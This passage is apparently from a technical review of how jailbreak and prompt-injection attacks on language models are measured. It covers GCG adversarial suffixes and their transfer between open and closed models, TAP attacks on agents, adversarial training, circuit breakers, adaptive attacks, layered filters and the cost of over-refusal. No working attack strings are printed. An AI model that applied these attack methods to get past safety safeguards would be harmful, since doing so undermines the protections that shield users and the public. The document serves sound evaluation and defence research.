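Mazeika and colleagues trained the model R2D2 to resist GCG. With the standard function, most of its batched responses differed from the first token onward, so a test of this defence could have scored responses quite unlike those the model gives to single prompts. Phi-3-mini was an exception, as the standard function matched its single-prompt responses slightly better.

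The two sets of figures for Llama 3.1 are inconsistent. If 71% of its responses matched for all 256 tokens, the average match would be at least 182 tokens, not 53. Both measures favour the new function on this model, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The measures also compare the wording of responses, so two refusals phrased differently count as a mismatch even though the attack failed both times. They therefore don't show how much batching changes the success rate. The team warns that results may still vary slightly between types of hardware, even with the new function and every seed fixed.

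## Do prompts optimised on one model work on another?

Outsiders can't compute a closed model's gradients, so they attack it with GCG by optimising a prompt on an open model, called the source model, and sending the finished prompt to the closed one. The transfer rate is how often prompts optimised on the source model succeed on a different model.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* pointed out as early as 2019 that a short sequence of tokens that works on any input makes attacks easier. Whoever finds the sequence can share it with people who couldn't have run the search themselves, and they can use it without access to the attacked model's weights.

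### Across requests and across models

A suffix may work on requests it was not optimised on, or on other models, and papers call both properties "universal". In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) call the first intra-model transfer and the second inter-model transfer. An attack on a closed chatbot needs inter-model transfer, and often intra-model transfer too.

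GCG can search for both at once by adding up losses. Suppose an attacker has two requests and two open models, and is choosing between two candidate suffixes (the losses are invented):

| Candidate | Model A, request 1 | Model A, request 2 | Model B, request 1 | Model B, request 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Second | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 5.0 |

A search for only request 1 on model A would keep the first candidate, but the joint search keeps the second, which is mediocre on every request and model. Before summing the gradients, the program limits the length of each so that no single request dominates. The models used in the search must share a vocabulary because each gradient has one number per vocabulary token. The finished suffix is ordinary text, so it can be given to any model.

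In Zou and colleagues' 2023 experiments, universal suffixes worked almost as well on new requests as on those used in the search. The success rate fell from 88% to 84% for the suffix made for Llama 2 7B, and from 100% to 98% for the one made for Vicuna 7B.

### The claims of 2023

Zou and colleagues' paper became famous because its suffixes transferred between models. Its introduction reports success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. The researchers optimised three suffixes on 25 requests each, then tested them on 388 new requests. They optimised two of the suffixes on both Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B, using different random seeds, and the third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open model.

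| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request and "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
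| Any of these four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The 66% and the 2.1% both come from the last row, which counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. For PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues also sampled eight responses to each prompt, at a temperature of 0.9, and counted a success if any of the eight was harmful. The 66% is therefore close to an any-of-32 rate, and even the 36.1% for a single suffix is an any-of-8 rate. The 2.1% applies to Claude 2 alone and amounts to about eight requests. The rate for Claude 1 was 47.9%.

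The 84% figure does not appear in the table. Another passage of the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, which don't match the table either. Whichever figures are right, a rate near 85% applies only to GPT-3.5, and only when the results of several suffixes are combined. The best single suffix of ordinary length succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 34.5% of requests to GPT-4.

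Later papers tend to omit the counting rule when they cite these results. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports transfer rates of over 45% on Claude 1 and GPT-4 and over 85% on GPT-3.5, without mentioning that these rates combine four suffixes.

The 2023 results show real transfer. Zou and colleagues ran the GPT and Claude models at temperature zero, so repeating the plain request would have added little to the first row, and 47.4% is far above 1.8%. The evidence is weaker for some of the open models, such as Pythia 12B, where the suffixes succeeded nearly every time but so did the phrase "Sure, here's".

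They also noticed that a longer search can make prompts transfer less well. In the run on four source models, the loss fell quickly in the first half and then levelled off, while the success rate on closed models rose in the first half and then declined. They read this as a sign of overfitting to quirks of the source models that other models don't share. Improving an attack on the source models can therefore weaken it on others, and a transfer rate measured after 500 steps may be lower than the rate the same run reached earlier.

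### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the transfer claim more widely. They repeated the search on the same groups of source models, made three suffixes for each group, and tried them on 13 open models. They reported net rates (the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it) and set negative results to zero. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests used in the search, so the suffixes had to carry over to new models but not to new requests.

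The suffixes transferred to some models but not others. Suffixes from two of the three groups had some success on MPT 7B, and the Vicuna-only suffixes worked to some extent on Guanaco 7B. On Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average net rate was zero. These three models had safety training by preference optimisation (DPO or a related method). Models fine-tuned only on example answers were easier to attack, although OpenChat 3.5, which was trained this way, also resisted.

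Meade and colleagues then ran the search on the preference-trained models, alone and in pairs. Suffixes worked on a Llama 2 model only if the search had included that model. Those optimised on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa.

That last result is weak evidence against the transfer of working suffixes, because the suffixes often failed on their own source model too. On Llama 2 13B the average net rate was 4 points, or one request in 25. Two of the three suffixes optimised jointly on both sizes of Llama 2 drew no harmful response from either. Zou and colleagues had reached an 88% success rate on Llama 2 7B with a suffix of the same length, so the search can succeed on that model. Meade and colleagues used a different judge, Llama Guard, and cut responses off after 64 tokens, which may have hidden some successes.

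Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little to GPT-4, and they don't deny that transferable suffixes exist. They call GCG unreliable because most runs fail to find a good suffix, and they call transfer inconsistent because a suffix from one group of source models fails on most other models. In the journal version, which has the milder title *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), they describe the suffixes as "not consistently transferable". This and the earlier finding by Zou and colleagues that three suffixes could break several models can both be true. Meade and colleagues want papers to state the number of runs, because readers who see only the best suffix can't tell how many runs it took to find.

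Transfer between requests was much more successful. Most suffixes optimised on the fine-tuned models also worked for new requests on a range of subjects.

### Ten thousand suffixes per model

Three suffixes per group is a small sample for an attack whose results vary so much between runs. Ball and colleagues made 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models (Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B) by running GCG with 100 different seeds on each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. When checked against human labels, their judge agreed 98.65% of the time.

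Success depended on both the request and the suffix, since some suffixes worked on many requests and some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes. A suffix could fail on the request it was optimised for but succeed on others. The models also differed widely. Qwen was the most vulnerable, and Llama 3.2 was much more resistant.

On Llama 3.2, a suffix made for one request rarely worked on another. In a smaller test with 20 requests, none of which the model answered without a suffix, the average suffix succeeded on 1.4% of them. The gap between this and the 84% for Llama 2's universal suffix suggests that transfer between requests comes mostly from optimising on many requests together, although the two results came from different models and judges.

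Ball and colleagues tested transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen in both directions. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen much more often than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2, which was very rare. A suffix strong enough to break the more resistant model may easily break the weaker one. But Qwen also gave way most often to its own suffixes, so the asymmetry may only reflect how easy Qwen is to break. Because the transfer rate depends on direction, researchers who report it need to state which model was the source.

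### From a small open model to GPT-5

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tests the most recent closed models in this literature, but it studies prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction, for instance by sending a message the user never asked for. A program checks whether the action took place, so the measured success rates are free of the judging errors that affect jailbreak studies.

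Hofer and colleagues used GCG to optimise 15 tokens before the hidden instruction and 15 after it, with Qwen3 4B as the source model. They optimised some injections for a single pair of tasks (the user's and the attacker's) and others for many pairs at once. They then selected 20 pairs whose injections had worked on the source model and tried those injections on seven other models.

| Attacked model | Made for one task pair | Made for many |
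|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The injections kept between a third and three quarters of their success rate on other models in the Qwen family. They nearly always failed on models outside it, though Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception. Hofer and colleagues conclude that GCG's suffixes are largely specific to a model family.

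Some of the success within the family may not be due to the optimised tokens. On Qwen3 4B, the instruction without any adversarial tokens succeeded about 25% of the time in one of the four task areas, 20% in another and almost never in the other two, or roughly 11% overall. The 20 selected pairs had all produced at least one success, so they were probably easier than average. If the larger Qwen models also follow the instruction alone on such tasks, the optimised tokens contributed less than the table suggests.

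Hofer and colleagues also replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlists with random tokens, and the attack did about as well on the source model (33% against 25%, on two of the task areas). The suffixes that failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore came from a search that gained little from its gradients.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested whether ordinary jailbreaks transfer to Qwen3 8B, which stood in for a closed model. Suffixes optimised on a small open model succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. These rates come from very short searches and count a request as a success if any of 10 attempts worked. The paper's description of the experiment gives the source model as Tulu 3 8B after DPO, but its results, tables and figures give it as Qwen2.5 0.5B.

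If the prompts were optimised on Qwen2.5 0.5B, the result is transfer between model families, because Tulu 3 is built on Llama 3.1. The paper's efficiency figures support this reading. The transfer attack gained 4.9 thousandths of risk per unit of computation, against 1.0 for GCG run directly on the Tulu model. Because the transfer attack succeeded less often, it could not have been five times as efficient if it had also searched on Tulu, but it could have been if it searched on a model one-sixteenth the size.

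### A share of what?

In Hofer and colleagues' transfer test, the injections succeeded 61.3% of the time on the source model, but this rate covers only 20 task pairs, selected because the injections had worked on them. GCG's overall success rate on that model, across all 80 task pairs, was 23.0%. Every transfer rate in the table above is calculated on the selected pairs.

To illustrate the effect this choice can have, a hypothetical attacker makes one suffix for each of 100 requests on source model A, does the same on source model B, and sends all 200 suffixes to the same closed model. For simplicity, the example assumes that any suffix that failed on its source model also fails on the closed model.

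| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Suffixes that work on the source model | 20 | 80 |
| Of these, also work on the closed model | 10 | 24 |
| Transfer rate, all 100 requests | 10% | 24% |
| Transfer rate, only suffixes that worked on the source | 50% | 30% |

Model A looks better in the last row, and Model B looks better in the row above it. The rate over all requests measures what share of them an outsider could get answered. The rate over working suffixes measures how often a suffix that works on the source model also works on the target. This second rate is more useful for explaining transfer, and for an attacker who discards failed suffixes before sending anything.

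In the Qwen family, the success rate on Qwen3 32B was 40% of the single-pair rate (24.7/61.3). If the same share held across all 80 pairs, and if failed injections never transferred, the overall rate would be roughly 40% of 23.0%, or 9%. The second assumption is probably a little too strict, because Ball and colleagues found that some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others.

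The uncertainty over Ehghaghi and colleagues' source model affects the transfer rate when it is measured as a share of working suffixes rather than of all requests. GCG succeeded on 99% of HarmBench requests to Qwen2.5 0.5B, so if that was the source, 15% of all requests is also about 15% of the working suffixes. GCG succeeded on only 52% with the Tulu model, so if that was the source, the same 15% could be as much as 29% of the working suffixes.

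A third denominator leaves out requests that the attacked model answers even without a suffix. If the closed model in the invented case would have answered eight of A's ten requests anyway, the suffixes made a difference for only two. Meade and colleagues subtract the rate at which the model answers without a suffix. Zou and colleagues report that rate separately, and it was 8.0% for GPT-4. Ball and colleagues omit such requests from their charts.

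### Why some prompts transfer

Zou and colleagues suggested that shared training data might explain why suffixes optimised on Vicuna worked so well on OpenAI's models, since Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. If so, a source model trained on some company's outputs should produce suffixes that work best on that company's models. The 2023 results fit this prediction only loosely. The Vicuna suffixes did about as well on PaLM-2 (31.7%) as on the GPT models, although the attack had eight chances per prompt on PaLM-2. Zou and colleagues also tried source models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs and found that their suffixes transferred better than those from other sources. But they averaged the result over a range of closed models, so it is unclear whether the gain was largest on Claude, as it should be if the explanation is right.

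*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) proposes a more general cause. It suggests that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents its input internally, so the same jailbreak should work on models with similar internal representations.

To measure similarity, they gave 10,000 harmless prompts to each of 20 open models and recorded each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) at the end of the prompt. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations. The more two models' lists overlap, the more similar the models are. For example, with lists of three, if the prompts closest to prompt a are b, c and d in one model and b, c and e in another, the lists share two of four distinct prompts and the score is 0.5. Because all the prompts are harmless, the score doesn't depend on how the models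 refuse.

They then ran 33 fixed jailbreak strategies on 313 requests, took ten responses to each prompt, and measured how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was never poor between highly similar models, but ranged from poor to good between dissimilar ones. The relationship was tighter for models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The findings of Angell and colleagues have two limits when applied to gradient-based attacks. They tested templates, encodings and similar strategies, not GCG suffixes. They also measured prediction with the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If ten out of 10,000 prompts succeed on the target model, and those ten scored highest on the source model, the AUROC is a perfect 1.0 while the transfer rate is 0.1%.

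Similar models also tend to share a developer and training data, so the correlation alone cannot separate this explanation from the previous one. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly, by training three source models to imitate the responses of a model from another family to harmless prompts. This made the models' representations more alike, and jailbreaks then transferred better, including those from white-box attacks run on the retrained source. This is the best causal evidence so far, and it supports both explanations, because Vicuna's developers had also trained their model on another model's outputs.

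Ball and colleagues studied how a successful suffix changes a model's activations. They subtracted the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. This difference is called the refusal direction because earlier researchers had found that adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes the model refuse less often. The "push" of a suffix is how far it moves a request's activations back along this direction.

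Suppose activations had only two numbers and the refusal direction lay along the first. Adding the suffix moves a request from (6, 2) to (1, 5). The push away from refusal is 6 − 1 = 5, and the sideways shift is 5 − 2 = 3.

If refusal works this way, suffixes with a stronger push should transfer to more requests, and they did on all four models. With the other measures held at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and 3 on Llama 3.2. For suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen, the factor was about 4. Too few suffixes succeeded in the opposite direction to find any pattern. Similarity of meaning between the old and new requests mattered much less, explaining at most 5% of the variation.

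Ball and colleagues also rewarded the push while searching for suffixes on Llama 3.2. In the best of six settings, the average suffix succeeded on 2.1% of the 20 requests, compared with 1.4% without the reward. The change is in the predicted direction but small. The push doesn't explain why a suffix found on one model should move another model's activations the same way, so it complements the account based on similar representations rather than replacing it.

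Another explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from earlier tokens when it processes a later one. According to *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), GCG suffixes work by dominating the information that reaches the last tokens of the chat template, just before the response begins. If so, a more dominant suffix leaves the wording of the request with less influence on whether the model refuses, and the most dominant suffixes should work for the most requests. The paper reports that pattern, and also that suppressing this dominance at least halved the attack's success with little loss of the model's usefulness. These results concern transfer between requests, not whether a suffix that dominates one model's attention also dominates another's.

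### What a low rate on a closed model means

Between 2023 and 2026, published attack success rates on closed models fell from 47.4% on GPT-3.5 with one suffix to under 2% on GPT-5. Newer models may well be harder to break this way, but these figures don't measure how much harder. The first is for jailbreaking and the second for prompt injection, and the attacks used different source models and requests.

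A low transfer rate does not show that a model would resist an attacker who had its weights. In Meade and colleagues' test, suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco did not make attacks on Llama 2 7B more successful, but suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimised on Llama 2 itself succeeded on most requests. A transferred suffix was built to change another model's probabilities, so it may fail because the attacked model is robust or only because that model differs from the source, and the transfer rate does not distinguish between the two.

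Other black-box attacks can succeed where transfer fails. Hofer and colleagues also attacked GPT-5 directly with TAP, which refines its prompts using GPT-5's responses. The version of TAP for many tasks succeeded in only 4.7% of runs, but over repeated attempts it worked at least once on 30% of the task pairs. In 2023, a member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the transferred suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, and nearly all of the requests then worked.

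With a commercial service, an outsider also can't tell whether an attack failed because of the model or because of the safeguards around it. Meade and colleagues left GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 out of their main analysis because the provider may have blocked known suffixes, and because outsiders don't know which filters and system prompts are used with the models. A filter that rejects gibberish would bring GCG's transfer rate close to zero without making the model itself more resistant.

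Only the developer, or someone it gives access to the weights, can run GCG directly on a closed model. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement of Astra whether any of its jailbreak tests used the model's gradients.

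## Does a low success rate show that a defence works?

Even when a developer runs GCG directly on its own model, it learns more from a success than from a failure. A response that people confirm to be harmful shows that the defence has a weakness, whereas a failed run shows only that this attack failed with this budget and these settings. A full GCG run tests only a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that experiments can never prove a defence robust; at most, they can show that an evaluator tried hard to break it and failed.

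A low success rate also doesn't show how close the model came to failing, since responses slightly less probable than the one tested may be harmful. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) proposes a measure of how reachable harmful output is and finds that models with identical attack success rates can score differently on it.

### Hidden gradients in image models

Researchers who defended image classifiers had the same problem earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The defences' developers claimed that all nine withstood attackers with white-box access, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the attack could no longer compute a useful gradient, although images that fooled the classifier still existed.

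Suppose a defence rounds the brightness of every pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier processes the image. Changing a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 has no effect, because both round to 0.5. The gradient is therefore zero, and the attack can't use it to choose how to change the pixel. But changing the pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 moves the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, and enough such jumps can still change the classifier's answer. A standard gradient attack would fail even if the classifier were as easy to fool as it was without the defence.

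The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways a defence can hide gradients. It can make them non-existent or incorrect, as rounding does. It can randomise them by making random changes to the input or the network. It can also make them vanish or explode by running the network repeatedly on its own output.

One warning sign is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, which *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls a strong indication of hidden gradients. An attacker with the weights can do everything an outsider can, so a worse result suggests that the white-box attack was poor. Researchers later began to use a checklist of five such signs as a sufficient test for hidden gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, so a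 defence can pass the checklist and still depend on hidden gradients.

A defence that only scrambled the gradients would probably not stop GCG, because GCG uses gradients only to shortlist candidates and then compares them by their exact loss. Hofer and colleagues' version, which used random shortlists, did about as well as the original. But GCG also depends on its target string, and a defence can make that string very unlikely without making harmful answers unlikely.

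### What a standard GCG test can reveal

A standard test runs the published attack unchanged, with its usual suffix and target strings, against the defended model. A low success rate then means different things depending on how the defence works.

A perplexity filter rejects improbable text, including nearly all of GCG's usual suffixes, so the resistance rate approaches 100%. This shows that the filter detects gibberish, but not that it would stop readable prompts or a version of GCG that searches only for text the filter accepts. In Boreiko and colleagues' experiments, a similar restriction lowered GCG's success rate by only four points. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested a perplexity filter alone against five attacks, three of which use templates or another language model, and found that it reduced their success rates by only 19.2% on average.

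A random perturbation defence changes parts of the prompt before the model processes it. Suppose it replaces each token with probability 10%, and a 20-token suffix works only if it stays intact. A suffix that always worked before the defence now has a one-shot success rate of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the attacker sends the same prompt ten times and the defence draws new changes each time, the chance of at least one success is about 73%. The one-shot rate would therefore make the defence look much stronger than it is against a persistent attacker. A test that ran GCG without the random changes and added them only for the final response would also miss any suffixes that tolerate small changes.

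Popovic and colleagues report that image-model defences based on random noise often get most of their robustness from hiding gradients. The same may not be true of defences that randomly change text, but the finding is a good reason to test them with more than the standard attack.

Another defence, which reduces the suffix's influence on the model's attention, at least halved GCG's success in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. GCG is an appropriate first test because the defence targets the mechanism that GCG's suffixes appear to use. The result is therefore weak evidence about PAIR, which rewrites the whole prompt and adds no separate suffix.

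### R2D2, a model trained against GCG

Adversarial training adds attacks to a model's training data. Mazeika and colleagues used GCG to generate the attacks for their defence, R2D2. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce a single prompt for a 7B model, so they couldn't start new searches at every training step. They kept a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and continued to improve them as the model changed.

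1. Pick eight prompts from the pool and run five steps of GCG on each, using the current version of the model.
2. Adjust the model's weights so that the target string becomes less likely after these prompts and a fixed refusal becomes more likely.
3. Train on ordinary conversations in the same update, so that the model remains useful.

Training also reset a fifth of the pool every 50 steps. Over 500 steps, each place in the pool received on average 500 × 8 / 180 ≈ 22 updates, or about 111 steps of GCG.

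The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model and similar training but no training to avoid harmful answers. The table gives attack success rates on the 400 text requests in HarmBench. AutoDAN tries to make the model produce the same target strings as GCG does, while TAP, like PAIR, has an attacker model refine the prompts.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 65.8% | 14.2% |
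| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

A report that used only GCG would give R2D2 a resistance rate of 94.5%, but its rate against TAP was 39.2%, less than six points better than Zephyr's. Beyer and colleagues attribute this pattern to a leak between training and testing, because R2D2 learned to avoid the same target strings that GCG and AutoDAN later tried to produce. PAIR relies much less on a fixed target. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may need several kinds of attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues found the opposite problem in a safety-trained Qwen3 model, whose extra training helped against PAIR but not against GCG.

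Requests to R2D2 also succeeded less often with a GCG suffix than without one. The difference was largest for the 100 requests that come with supporting material, which succeeded 48% of the time without a suffix and 21% with one. R2D2 may have learned to refuse anything that looks like GCG's output, whatever the request. If so, part of its 94.5% resistance comes from recognising the attack and would not help against someone who sends the request without a suffix.

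Averaging over many attacks can hide the weakness too. Mazeika and colleagues report that R2D2 had the third-lowest average attack success rate of all the models they tested. But seven of the 15 attacks in their results are GCG, variants of it or related searches over tokens. The average success rate against R2D2 is 2.7% for those seven and 33.6% for the other eight, so a different mix of attacks could have made R2D2 rank as much less robust.

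Black-box attacks succeeded on R2D2 where GCG failed. In image research, this is a warning sign of hidden gradients, but it doesn't prove that R2D2's gradients are hidden. Black-box and white-box attacks on an image classifier usually search the same set of small changes, so a black-box success proves that the white-box attack missed something. GCG and PAIR search different sets of prompts, so PAIR's success doesn't prove that GCG missed a working suffix. GCG could not reach a low loss on R2D2, which may be because working suffixes are rare or because the search missed them.

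### Circuit breakers under different tests

Training with circuit breakers moves a model's internal activations for harmful text away from their original values, while keeping those for harmless text close to the original. This should disrupt a harmful answer as the model starts to produce it, whatever the attacker's prompt. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) checked this mechanism by placing the start of a harmful answer in Llama 3 8B's response and comparing the activations with and without the defence.

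The original circuit breakers paper claimed high robustness even against embedding-level attacks, which change the model's numerical input directly. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made a few changes to such an attack and reached a 100% success rate, as reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. Nobody can send such an attack as text, but other researchers have since tested the defence with text prompts.

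| Test | Input | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Geisler and colleagues, GCG with the usual target | Text | 2% |
| Beyer and colleagues, GCG with 250 steps and 50 responses | Text | 11% |
| Geisler and colleagues, GCG with a judge-based objective | Text | 50% |
| Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attack | Text | 100% |
| Schwinn and Geisler, embedding-level attack | Numerical | 100% |

These tests use different requests, judges and counting rules, so the gaps between their results are imprecise. Geisler and colleagues' two results, which differ in the attack's objective, are the most directly comparable. The 2% is correct for one attack but a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

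Judge errors can also make circuit breakers look worse than they are. Beyer and colleagues cite a study by Hughes and colleagues in which judges produced more false positives on circuit-breaker models than on ordinary ones. A defence can change a model's responses so much that they no longer resemble the judge's training examples. A disrupted response may begin by agreeing and then turn into nonsense, without a clear refusal. Such errors raise the measured success rate even if the defence stops every attack. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand, so judge errors are unlikely to explain their 100% success rate.

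### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes adaptive evaluation as necessary for credible safety claims. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original evaluations had found rates near zero for the majority. They attribute the low original rates to tests that used either fixed lists of old prompts or general-purpose attacks with small budgets.

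Adaptive tests are hard to standardise. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defence and largely kept the original papers' differing test conditions, so they warn against using their figures to rank the defences. Results also depend on the evaluator's skill and effort. On a selected subset of their tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants in a competition collectively succeeded every time. This shows that a defence can withstand a strong automated attack and still have weaknesses. It doesn't show that a typical person beats the search, because the human figure counts a success if any of the more than 500 participants found one.

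*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises almost always failed, and most successes came from attacks that revised their prompts repeatedly.

### Raising the cost and adding layers

Defenders can reply that a defence doesn't have to stop every attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it costs less than the attacker gains. If finding a working prompt costs $500 and the answer is worth $100 to the attacker, the defence is good enough. This argument is weaker when the attacker can reuse the prompt. If a $500 universal suffix works for 1,000 requests, the cost falls to 50 cents per request.

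Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computation that would take. In their view, a defence that fails after 24 hours on a cluster of processors is not secure in the way that encryption is. They still see practical value in filters that stop unsophisticated attackers. A defender who claims only that a defence makes attacks require more computation should report how much the attack needed, since a success rate at one budget cannot support that claim.

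Commercial services also combine several defences, so running GCG on the model alone doesn't measure how well the whole system resists attacks. Luo and Han tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, including filters that screen requests, instructions added to the prompt, and filters that screen responses. They used older models to select three combinations of defences, then tested these on two newer models with 200 HarmBench requests. They also sent 250 harmless requests from XSTest, a set designed to provoke mistaken refusals. Without the added defences, neither model refused any of the harmless requests.

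| Combination | Cut in attack success, GPT-5.4-mini | Cut in attack success, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Harmless requests refused, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two request filters, a safety instruction and three response filters | 100.0% | 96.3% | 19 and 20 |
| Two request filters and two response filters | 92.3% | 96.1% | 20 and 18 |
| Two request filters with less memory use | 90.4% | 84.8% | 3 and 3 |

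The percentages are relative reductions in success rate, averaged over five attacks. A 90% reduction would lower the success rate from 50% to 5%, or from 10% to 1%.

Results for individual layers don't reliably predict the result of combining them. On the older models, the two filters in the last row reduced attack success by 54.0% and 79.9% when used separately. If they missed attacks independently, about 0.46 × 0.201 = 9% of the original successes would remain, a 91% reduction. The measured reduction was 86.7%. This calculation is rough because it averages over different attacks, but we would expect a shortfall if the filters tend to miss the same attacks.

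Luo and Han's results apply to black-box attacks with a single prompt. Their tests included GCG suffixes made on other models, but no gradient search against the combined system. They also chose the five attacks by their success on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. The reductions in attack success are therefore good evidence that layers help against existing attacks, but much weaker evidence that they help against an adaptive attacker. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

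### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refuses every request has a resistance rate of 100%, so a resistance rate means little unless we also know the share of harmless requests the model refuses. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its operator is choosing between two defences.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 10% | 5% |
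| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 8% |
| Harmful answers per day | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless requests refused per day | 999 | 7,992 |

Defence B halves the number of harmful answers but refuses almost 7,000 more harmless requests a day. That may be worthwhile if the five harmful answers it prevents would help someone build a weapon, but probably not if they would be rude jokes. Someone who saw only the resistance rates, 90% and 95%, would choose B without knowing about the extra refusals.

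XSTest includes questions that sound dangerous but are not, such as how to stab a balloon so that it pops. A model that refuses 8% of these questions won't necessarily refuse 8% of ordinary requests, so an operator would need a sample of real requests to estimate the number of mistaken refusals per day. Beyer and colleagues point out that testing for mistaken refusals takes little compute, since each request needs one response and no adversarial search.

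Many papers on defences report only a model's general ability, which doesn't show how often it refuses harmless requests. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, reported that R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar model. In Luo and Han's experiment, the fullest combination of defences slightly improved GPT-5.4-mini's score for answering ordinary instructions, even though the model refused 19 of the 250 harmless XSTest requests. Luo and Han conclude that these refusals don't reduce perceived usefulness, because they involve extreme borderline cases, such as a request for a fictional character's credit card details. But a test of mostly ordinary instructions would probably contain few such cases, so it could easily miss these refusals.

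## What would make the rates comparable?

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues compared ten papers on automated attacks and found at least nine different ways of evaluating the attacks. They released HarmBench as a common standard. JailbreakBench appeared the same year, the AdversariaLLM toolbox in November 2025, and version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Each leaves different choices to the experimenter.

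| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | AdversariaLLM | MLCommons v1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Fixed | Fixed | Choice of several sets | Fixed |
| Attacks | Any | Any | Twelve supplied, others allowed | Fixed, but secret |
| Attack budget | Not tracked | Free, queries recorded | Free, recorded in detail | Fixed, but secret |
| Judge | Fixed | Fixed | Choice of 13 | Fixed, but partly secret |
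| Attacker may use the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

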